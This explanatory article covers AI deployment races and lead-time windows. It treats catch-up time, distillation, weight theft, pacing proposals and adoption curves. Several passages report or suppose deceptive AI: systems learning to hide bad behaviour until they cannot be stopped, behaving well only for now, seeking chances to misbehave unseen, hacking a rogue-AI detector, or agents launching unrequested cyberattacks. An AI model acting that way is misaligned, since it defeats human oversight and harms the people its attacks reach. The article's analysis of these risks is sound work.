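# Lead-time windows and deployment races in transformative AI

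## What is the deployment problem, and what is a lead-time window?

The AI deployment problem is the question of how and when a developer should build and release very powerful AI systems while it is unsure how safe they are and how close other developers are to having their own. The alignment problem is the separate, technical question of how to make an AI system behave as its makers intend. A developer could solve the alignment problem for its own systems and still face the deployment problem, because its rivals could build unsafe ones.

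In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, compared the situation to a race across mined ground. Every racer wants to lead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine that endangers them all. Similarly, a company close to building extraordinarily powerful AI may cause a global disaster if it deploys hastily. If it waits, someone less cautious may deploy first and cause the same disaster. In a longer analysis that year, Karnofsky called these dangers action risk and inaction risk, respectively. Inaction risk is arguably larger, since a company that goes ahead when a careful one holds back may well be less careful.

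The deployment problem would remain even if making AI safe took little extra effort. Karnofsky imagined that a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, and still found the situation nerve-wracking, because many players could try to build such systems and some might skip the extra effort. For example, if each of ten developers independently had a 90% chance of making the extra effort, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35%.

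The dilemma also depends on how hard the danger is to see. If a simple test could expose an unsafe system, most developers would stop for their own sake. Karnofsky doubted that such a test would be easy to find. Developers correct bad behaviour by penalising it in training, which may teach a system to hide the behaviour until humans can no longer stop it. The potential money and power, by contrast, are obvious to everyone. Someone who expects clear warning signs, and expects rivals to heed them, should worry much less about the deployment problem than Karnofsky did.

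### Measuring a lead

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's main example is a system that can automate everything humans do to advance science and technology. A system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned otherwise. The leader is the developer or country that is ahead in capability, and those behind it are followers. A company's lead over its domestic competitors can be quite different from its country's lead over another country.

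People usually state a lead in months, but there are two ways to count them. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. The two numbers agree only if the follower covers the ground at the speed the leader did. With steady speeds on both sides,

catch-up time = raw lead × (leader's past speed ÷ follower's speed from now on).

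If the raw lead is six months, a follower with far fewer chips, moving at half the leader's speed, would need a year to reach the leader's current position. A follower that moves twice as fast as the leader, because it can copy what the leader had to discover, would need three months. Much of the disagreement over whether a leader can slow down without losing its lead comes from this difference in relative speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued for example that the real American advantage over China is computing power and not a few months of research, which is a claim more about the follower's future speed than about the raw lead.

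The lead-time window is the time between a careful leader having a usable system and a less careful rival having a comparable one. A leader that has just built a powerful system may not yet be able to trust it, so the window is roughly the time the rival still needs to catch up when the leader builds the system, minus the time the leader needs to make it safe. In his longer analysis, Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that could develop transformative AI within a year and had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy it. If Magma had twelve months and needed nine of them to make its system safe, its window would be three months, and if it needed fourteen, it would have no window.

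This subtraction treats the follower's speed as fixed, although a follower that can study the leader's newer releases may speed up. It also requires a judgement about which rival counts, because the window closes when a careless developer catches up, even one now in third place, but not when another careful developer does. The leader can also be wrong about whether the window has opened. Karnofsky warned that making a system safe enough to sell could take different and much less work than making it safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. A company with satisfied customers and no serious incidents might therefore believe it had a usable system when it had a misaligned one that was behaving well for the time being.

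The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely. The phrase is common among people who work at AI companies or write about them. For example, 80,000 Hours' 2025 podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discusses how Anthropic can compete despite the tax. In the Magma example, the tax is the nine months. Part of it could also be staff and chips used for safety work, which would slow the leader's progress.

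A leader spends its lead when it uses time ahead of rivals for safety work instead of further capability gains. If its catch-up time is six months and it devotes four months wholly to safety, a follower moving at a steady speed will be two months behind at the end. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a responsible developer written in early 2025, treats the lead as something to build up and then use. The developer may eventually want to "spend all their chips" on safety while it can still reduce the risks that other developers create.

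Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, without necessarily stopping. A company that paces itself alone uses up its lead, but if several companies slow by the same proportion, none loses its place. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni credited the term to Jasmine Wang, the co-author who had worked on safety at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He was explicit that it does not mean halting training.

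The takeoff period is the stretch from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in nearly all intellectual work. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones that help to place this period: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and a later one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Each month of lead contains more progress during takeoff. If AI research speeds up threefold, a six-month lead contains as much progress as eighteen months did before. If the leader's research speeds up before the follower's, the catch-up time also grows, even if the raw lead stays the same.

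### Two meanings of diffusion

Discussions of AI often use "diffusion" for two different processes, and the case for protecting the world through ordinary sales depends on distinguishing them. Adoption is when users and organisations take up an AI product. A hospital that buys an AI program to find security flaws in its network has adopted AI but has not learned how to build the program. Capability spread is when other developers gain an ability the leader already has. They may do this through their own research, by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are nearly all one needs to run a copy), or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

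Karnofsky gave two reasons to expect wide use of safe systems to protect people. If many organisations already use AI to find and patch security holes, a similarly powerful misaligned system will find fewer holes to exploit. A misaligned system will also have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it has to compete with safe systems of similar power. In both cases the protection has to be in place before the threat arrives. If a less careful rival is eight months behind, for example, a hospital has some protection if it has installed an AI security program and acted on its findings by month eight, but if it signs the contract in month ten, it has already spent two months exposed to whatever the rival's system can do.

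Adoption protects people only if enough of the right kind happens within the window, before capabilities spread more widely. A hundred million people using an aligned system to write letters would do little to secure a power grid, though their subscriptions might pay for work that does. Karnofsky also assumes that the safe systems are about as powerful as the dangerous ones. If a rival's system turns out to be stronger, defences that organisations put in place early in the window may be too weak by the end.

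The two processes are also not independent. A company that sells access to its best system gives competitors outputs to train on and shows them what is possible. Karnofsky thought that impressive demonstrations could spur incautious developers to race harder. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* counts this among the risks of a developer's own systems, which increase competitive pressure by existing and by being deployed widely. It also lists outside sales as a way to raise revenue and investment, which help a careful developer stay ahead. A leader that keeps its system private may have a longer window than one that sells widely, but it gets less protection per month and may get little overall.

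### Four uses of a window

Karnofsky and *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* divide up a careful developer's options differently, but most of what they propose comes under four headings.

- **Making one's own systems safe.** The leader uses the time, and the aligned systems it already has, to align stronger ones and to guard their weights against theft.
- **Deploying them for defence.** The leader sells or gives away systems that patch security holes, watch for misaligned AI and compete with unsafe products.
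- **Helping or persuading rivals to be safe.** The leader publishes its safety methods, offers evidence of the dangers and supports rules that would bind everyone.
- **Securing more time.** The leader makes deals with other developers to slow down, or helps governments to find dangerous projects and stop them.

These uses draw on the same staff and computing power, and they can work against one another. Publishing a safety method may reveal something about how to build powerful systems. Keeping a lead may require capability work that a developer would have to give up to make its own systems safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly wrote that a company trying to persuade rivals by example has more influence over the rest of the industry when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

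The helpful actions also differ in who will pay for them. Karnofsky thought that many were not the kind that normal market incentives would produce. No customer pays a company to merge with a competitor for the sake of caution, or to defend its weights against a foreign intelligence service when ordinary commercial security would do. Defensive deployment is a partial exception, because businesses already buy security software, and Karnofsky expected an aligned developer to sell such products as well as give them away. Adoption therefore deserves separate study. If ordinary sales provided much of the defense, a window could be useful even without an unusually virtuous leader or an agreement among governments.

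The leader must also use the window to bring about lasting safety, because otherwise it only delays the danger. Karnofsky described the goal as a state in which the risk of anyone, anywhere, deploying dangerous misaligned AI is very low. An international body might achieve this by monitoring AI projects with the help of aligned AI systems. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* considers how a single developer's part might end. The developer might hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy as its human staff, or join a long coordinated pause. If it can do neither, it might slow down alone and let others overtake it, in the hope that giving up its lead would make its warnings more credible.

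### From race models to the pacing debate

Formal work on the subject began before there was any system to deploy. *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016, is a mathematical model of rival teams that can give up safety for speed. Karnofsky's December 2022 essay focused instead on what a careful company should do when it is near the front of the race.

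In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments. Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. He thought researchers could learn little about systems that can act and deceive by studying systems that barely could, and compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race.

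By 2026 people inside the AI companies had taken up the argument. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by the start of December OpenAI also wanted to pace.

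Outside the companies, opinions range from pulling further ahead to stopping immediately. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026), the writer Dan Wang urged Americans to settle their fears of AI so that the country could extend its lead. Parrack, at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States has room to slow down. Sweet (2026) reported in *Who'll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas and regards rogue AI as a shared problem.

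Amodei wants to slow down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about time. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China.

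## How long are today's leads, and how fast would a follower catch up?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best American AI models roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave that range for the raw lead and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Both sets of figures are informed judgements, and measured gaps vary a good deal with the tests used and what counts as catching up.

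### What the measurements show

To measure a raw lead, evaluators test many models and look for the date when the leader first matched the follower's present score. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adapts a method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

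Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of fourteen. In the spring, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the newer Chinese model matched an American one that was six months older. On cyber tasks, the lag was only about four months.

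DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was two months behind. The difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on one published mathematics competition, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs from one programming language to another, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. A developer can tune a model to public tests, or train on them by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to general ability. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance.

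DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight models, so their lag matters beyond the contest between two countries. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run such a model, and CAISI noted that users who do so can get around its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked how quickly open-weight models gain hacking skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that recent ones performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

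The sharpest disagreement followed the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed, and pointed to K3's high place on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought the gap was nearly down to weeks.

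Broader tests do not support this. K3 scored 157.3 on the Epoch index, just below GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had released that model in early March, so K3 was a little over four months behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

K3 was further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of them. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. Still, a gap in hacking ability is more relevant to the lead-time window than a gap in popularity with users, because the window depends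 on how soon a careless rival has dangerous capabilities.

The company rankings also mix American and Chinese developers. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model above 161 on the Epoch index, less than a point apart, so each was the other's closest follower. The next closest was arguably the Chinese model Kimi K3, which scored above the best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (153.9 to 154.6), though the margins of error overlap.

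### Why points on an index are not months

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index, five points above the previous high. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3). Yet eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. OpenAI already had a strong model close to release when Fable came out, but public scores could not reflect it.

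Converting points to months also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. Models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same five points would equal ten months. Mowshowitz similarly said of Kimi K3 that the lag had shrunk in months, but "the months are denser now". If the frontier moves faster, a follower can be fewer months behind and still be just as far behind in capability.

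The two measures can disagree even for the same models over the same period. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models were 8 points behind from January to May. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of almost seven months. They reported four because they used a lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of their statistical resamplings. When they required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

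A percentage gap is even harder to convert into time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Closing it could take a few weeks if the remaining tasks are like the others, or a year if they are the hardest ones.

### Models the public cannot see

All these comparisons use models that evaluators could test, most of which are sold to the public. But the lead-time window depends on what each developer has built, released or not. Edwards and Emberson warned that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so public scores probably understate the lead of closed models over open ones.

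CAISI's July assessment gives some idea of the size of this effect, because it included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. On a benchmark of building software attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 38%, and GLM-5.2 21%. A comparison of only public models would have missed almost half the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American system.

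Followers have unreleased models too, as OpenAI's quick reply to Fable showed, so the real lead between two American companies could be longer or shorter than the public one. America's real lead over China is probably longer than the public one, because Chinese companies that give their weights away have less reason to hold back a finished model. This is a guess that only evaluators with access to internal models on both sides could check.

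### How a follower catches up

A follower needs computing power to do its own research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much as China. The AI Futures Project used a factor of five in a separate post, yet put China only three to six months behind. Anthropic drew the same contrast in May 2026, writing that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese developers were not far behind on model quality. According to the AI Futures Project, part of the explanation is that many companies and non-AI uses share the chips on both sides, so national totals can mislead. Followers also learn from leaders, which explains most of the rest.

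Followers can catch up with little effort when the leader publishes its methods. Even from a product announcement, rivals can learn that an approach works, which saves them from testing ones that don't. Employees who move to a competitor bring practical knowledge that never appears in a paper. None of the estimates above isolates the effect of staff moves.

Followers can take more from the leader through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leader's models. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) argued that Chinese developers use this and similar methods to compensate for their shortage of computing power. Each improvement that a leader releases to the public gives them better outputs to train on, and a competitor that collects those outputs slowly can look much like an ordinary heavy user.

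A follower can distill only what the leader's model will output for customers. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse to write attacks, because there would be few good examples to copy. This is only a hypothesis, and K3's developers may instead have put less effort into hacking.

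A follower can catch up much faster by stealing a model's weights, because it then needs only the chips to run them. Stolen algorithms for training models efficiently take longer to use, because the thief still has to do the training, but they also help with the thief's next model. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from having security that could withstand a foreign state.

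Different measures slow different ways of catching up. Chip export controls slow a follower's own research and limit how many copies of a stolen model it can run. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that these controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Better security makes theft harder. Restricting a model's release reduces distillation, but also revenue and adoption. There are signs that the combination is starting to work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

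### Working out the catch-up time

If much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, the follower will slow down when the leader stops. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put this into an equation:

follower's monthly progress = own research + *d* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here *d* is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month using knowledge from the leader. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, and nothing once it has closed.

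Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead, with a raw lead of six months. To keep pace, the follower must cover 100 units every six months, or 16.7 a month. Say that 3.4 of these come from its own research and 13.3 from the leader, so that *d* is 13.3%. Now the leader stops. In the first month the follower still moves at nearly its old speed. When the gap is down to 50 units, it gets only 6.6 a month from the leader and moves at 10. Near the end it has little more than its own 3.4. For steady research, Gan showed that

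catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from the leader divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example *u* is 3.9, and the catch-up time comes to twelve months, twice the raw lead.

Gan's full model speeds up research over time by adding computing power that doubles every six months and AI that makes researchers more productive as it improves. Gan chose the follower's parameters to give a six-month raw lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. With those values, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader.

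The same model shows how long the follower would take alone. On Gan's scale the leader stops at 0 and the follower starts at −0.0585. With only its own research, its speed after *t* months at capability *F* is 0.001616 × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*F*. Integrating this until the follower reaches 0 gives

(10^0.0585 − 1) ÷ ln 10 = 0.001616 × (12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1),

so the catch-up time *T* is 20.3 months. At its initial speed the follower would need about 41 months, but growing computing power and better AI halve that.

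The table compares this result with the milder changes that Gan simulated.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Learns from the leader at half the rate | 14.9 |
| Learns nothing from the leader | 20.3 |

The simulated cut in learning was larger than the cut in research, so the table does not show that curbing distillation is more effective than restricting chips. Gan found that when the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, a 10% cut in either learning or research adds about 0.6 months. The better policy in that case is whichever 10% cut costs less to achieve, but the model does not include costs.

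The one-year catch-up time is also an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then worked out what share of a follower's progress must come from the leader for both to hold. Nobody has measured this share directly. In the simpler version with steady research, it would be 94% for a raw lead of four months and 58% for a raw lead of eight months.

The 81% figure may be too high. It implies that the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If China has a tenth of America's computing power, the same model puts its research at about a third of the American speed, since quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. Gan also tried stronger followers with the same six-month lag. One whose own research ran at 27% of the leader's speed caught up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% took 7.6. Someone who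 trusts the ratio of computing power more than the AI Futures Project's judgement would therefore expect a catch-up time of eight or nine months. This correction is rough at best, because national totals are a crude guide to what one leading company can do.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down keeps some of its lead if it still moves faster than the follower could alone. If the leader in the earlier example, which is 100 units ahead, slows from 16.7 units a month to 10, the gap shrinks towards 50 units, where the follower also moves at 10. The follower never overtakes, but the catch-up time falls from twelve months to about eight, so the leader could not later stop for as long without losing its lead.

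If the leader slows to 2 units a month, the follower overtakes it after about 18 months, because the follower's own research progresses faster than that. A follower needs its own research to pull ahead because learning from the leader can only bring it level.

In Gan's full model, the leader can slow down a great deal. At full speed it uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, but about 0.85% is enough to stay ahead until it finishes the takeoff period. If it uses only 0.5% for this and a quarter for safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These low thresholds depend on the same weak follower, and the leader could slow down much less against a rival with stronger research of its own.

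A leader that is overtaken can regain the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from. Regaining the lead is less reassuring for safety than for national prestige, because the lead-time window would already have closed.

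### Can slowing down widen a lead?

The AI Futures Project argues that it can, if the leader uses the time to improve its security. In Gan's equation, the follower learns gradually, but stealing the leader's weights could close the whole gap in a day. If a leader races to superhuman AI with poor security, China might therefore have the same system almost immediately.

For example, suppose a company could build such a system in 12 months but needs 18 to protect it from a foreign intelligence service. If it races, and spies copy the weights a month after it finishes, its lead is one month. If it takes 18 months and its rival catches up somewhat, it might finish with a four-month lead that it can keep. Going slower also leaves the rival with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal along the way. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit of slowing down even if China refuses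 to do the same.

The argument holds only if security is the slower of the two jobs. If the company could finish the security work in 12 months by hiring more people, it would do better to hire them than to slow down. The rival must also be unable to build the system alone in the meantime, and the company must improve its security during the delay. If its weights remain easy to steal, it has given up part of its lead and a theft could still eliminate the rest at once.

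### Leads in earlier races

Today's AI leads look short compared with those in the table of strategically important technology races in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union took just over four years to follow, in August 1949, even though its spies had obtained details of the American design. Other leads were much shorter. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later.

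The length of a lead depends heavily on what counts as comparable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion nine months after the first full American hydrogen bomb test in November 1952, but took three years to test a two-stage design like the American one. Similarly, Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models in users' votes, four months behind on a broad index, and well short of them at hacking.

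Atomic bombs also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which took years to produce even for a country that knew the design. A developer that steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Unlike the United States with its bombs, AI companies also make their money by selling the public access to their models, and rivals can learn from those models.

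## Can ordinary adoption put aligned systems in place before misaligned ones spread?

A careful leader could use a window of a few months to sell its aligned systems as widely as possible, so that safe AI is already in wide use when a careless rival's system arrives. Karnofsky developed this idea most fully in his longer 2022 analysis, which divides the future into three phases. In the first, nobody has an AI system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. In the second, a careful developer has such a system and can sell it widely, but others may still deploy misaligned systems of similar power. The third begins once that danger is very low everywhere.

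Karnofsky hoped that a lead in this phase would reinforce itself. A careful developer would release a powerful, safe system before anyone else had one. Customers and governments would adopt it widely because they regarded it as safe, and it would attract money and computing power. The developer would then use its aligned systems to help build the next generation, which it would again release first. Karnofsky returned to the idea in June 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, where he called a world in which aligned AIs heavily outnumber misaligned ones "a key hope". He also disclosed there that his wife was the president of Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

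The plan relies partly on ordinary sales, but Karnofsky contrasted his view with the common one that companies should release exciting applications as quickly and widely as possible.

### What each step needs

Computer security is the part closest to an existing business, and governments could require important organisations to use the leader's security programs. An AI program can find a flaw quickly and may also write the fix, but the owner of the affected computer still has to install it. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner during working hours, or may own equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so owners who haven't installed it are in more danger until they do. Developers can reduce this problem by letting defenders use a new capability first, as some tried to do in 2026. Better computer security does little against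 threats that bypass computers, such as an engineered biological virus.

Aligned systems also make it harder for misaligned ones to earn money, but only if customers prefer the safe product. A developer that skipped safety work can charge less, and a misaligned system that behaves well for now looks just as good to a buyer. Competition for customers also doesn't stop a system that steals money or gets it from a government. Karnofsky suggested that developers might offer products only to states that allow monitoring of their AI projects. That would give states a reason to cooperate, but it would leave people in the other states unprotected.

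Detecting rogue AI takes software, data and authority. Karnofsky imagined the leader's systems searching public data and data from its own products for signs of misaligned AI. An international agency with enough power could require more thorough monitoring. A company that sees only its own customers' activity would miss a dangerous model running in a competitor's data centre. False alarms are another problem. If a detector checked 100 million AI agents a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, each of which someone would have to investigate before shutting anything down. A capable AI might also hack the detector, which would be a complicated program that takes in data from untrusted sources and needs constant updates.

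A developer can speed up safety research without customers, although customers' payments can fund the chips. In the playbook, Karnofsky argued that a lead of several months could allow "huge amounts" of automated alignment research. If that research failed, the AIs doing it could instead produce strong demonstrations of the danger. The developer must be able to trust the AIs' work, and Karnofsky warned that alignment methods that work at first may stop working as systems become more capable.

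Governments could use aligned systems as advisers, or learn from them how dangerous other systems are. Karnofsky thought one really convincing demonstration could do a lot to get safety standards adopted. In his example, training appears to remove a system's bad behaviour, but researchers then examine its internal workings and find that it checks every situation for a chance to misbehave unseen. Officials would have to believe this evidence from a company with a financial interest in the rules, and act on it within months.

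Karnofsky's playbook also suggests that a careful company could avoid speeding up the industry by never releasing anything more advanced than what its competitors had already released. A company that followed this rule for every product would put no aligned system in place ahead of its rivals, so it would not use its lead time to protect anyone outside the company. It could instead hold back its general model and release only a narrow defensive tool early, if it can separate the two.

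### How much adoption fits into a window

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Adoption is slow while few people have the technology, fastest when about half do, and slow again as only the reluctant remain. In the standard mathematical version, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same percentage every month. If a technology starts at 10% adoption and takes *T* years to get from 10% to 90%, then after *t* years

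adoption = 1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 81^(−*t*/*T*)).

The table applies this formula to three imaginary technologies to show how much the speed matters. It is not a forecast about AI.

| Time from 10% to 90% | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 years | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 years | 13% | 16% | 25% |

In a six-month window, the fast technology reaches half of its potential users and the slow one gains about six percentage points. A product that starts at 1% would reach only about 8% of users in that time on the one-year curve, and less than 2% on the four-year curve.

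The leader can therefore gain a great deal by having customers before the window opens. If half of all hospitals already subscribe to its security program, it can replace the model behind that program overnight without the hospitals having to make a new decision. Similarly, when one of the few companies that make widely used operating systems or run large data centres fixes a flaw, the fix can reach hundreds of millions of people through automatic updates. Counting the decisions that people must make within the window is probably more useful than counting eventual users.

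A high adoption rate can overstate how well a sector is protected. If 90 of 100 power companies have secured their networks, an attacker can target one of the other ten. An attack will do far less damage if those ten are small and isolated than if they supply a capital city.

### How quickly people and organisations take up AI

Individuals have taken up generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) faster than they took up personal computers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4% of Americans between 18 and 64 said they used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached little more than half that share three years after they first went on sale.

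Use at work has grown more slowly. In a Pew Research Center survey, 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. If that share kept following an S-curve towards 100%, it would take about 13 years to go from 10% to 90%, and would rise only from 21% to 24% in six months. One year's change in a survey is weak evidence for such a long projection, and adoption may have sped up since. Even so, AI capability was growing faster. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months, so it more than tripled in a year.

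Older technologies took far longer to spread. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found in 2010 that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies arrived faster. The 45-year average includes the time a machine took to reach poor and distant countries, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open an AI program the day a company releases it. The study is a better guide to how unevenly protection might spread across the world than to how fast an American bank could install it.

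Some of the organisations that most need protection are among the slowest to adopt AI. In a 2022 article for the Brookings Institution, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis blamed the slow uptake of AI in health care on the limits of the algorithms, poor access to data, regulation and badly aligned incentives. Better AI removes the first obstacle and may help with the second, but a hospital's lawyers and regulators will work at much the same speed as before.

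Waiting can also be sensible for a firm that fully understands the technology. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), a venture capital investor, modelled a firm that can install AI now, run a small trial, or wait a year and see how much AI has improved. The firm cannot recover the cost of installing, and the installed system gains only part of any later improvement. Tewari found that faster progress can make immediate installation less attractive.

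Suppose that today's AI would save a hospital $1 million a year and costs $1.5 million to install. The hospital looks two years ahead, and an installed system captures a fifth of next year's improvement. If next year's AI would save $2 million, installing now yields 1 − 1.5 + 1.2 = $0.7 million over the two years and waiting yields 2 − 1.5 = $0.5 million, so the hospital installs now. If next year's AI would save $3 million, installing now yields $0.9 million and waiting yields $1.5 million, so the hospital waits. Running a trial this year and installing next year might be better still. If the trial costs $0.2 million and makes the hospital a fifth better at using AI, next year's savings rise to $3.6 million, and the hospital gains 3.6 − 1.5 − 0.2 = $1.9 million.

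This weakens a plan that relies on adoption during the takeoff period, because firms would have the most reason to wait when AI is improving fastest. Surveys might also count the hospital as an AI user during its trial year, while most of its network is still unprotected. The best remedy is to make upgrades easy. If the installed system captured four fifths of the improvement, installing now would yield $2.1 million, more than either alternative. Security software that updates itself may come close to this.

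Tewari's model contains no attackers. If the hospital expected an attack during the year of waiting, it would have another reason to install at once, but in the example this would be better than waiting for the trial only if the hospital expected to avoid more than $1 million in losses. It would also count only its own losses, and not the damage to, say, ten other hospitals that attackers could reach through its network. This is a reason for governments to pay for the protection or require it.

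### Could advanced AI install itself?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will stay slow even if capabilities advance quickly, because it is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor gave little weight to the survey that found 40% of adults using generative AI, because most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and because trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a personal computer did.

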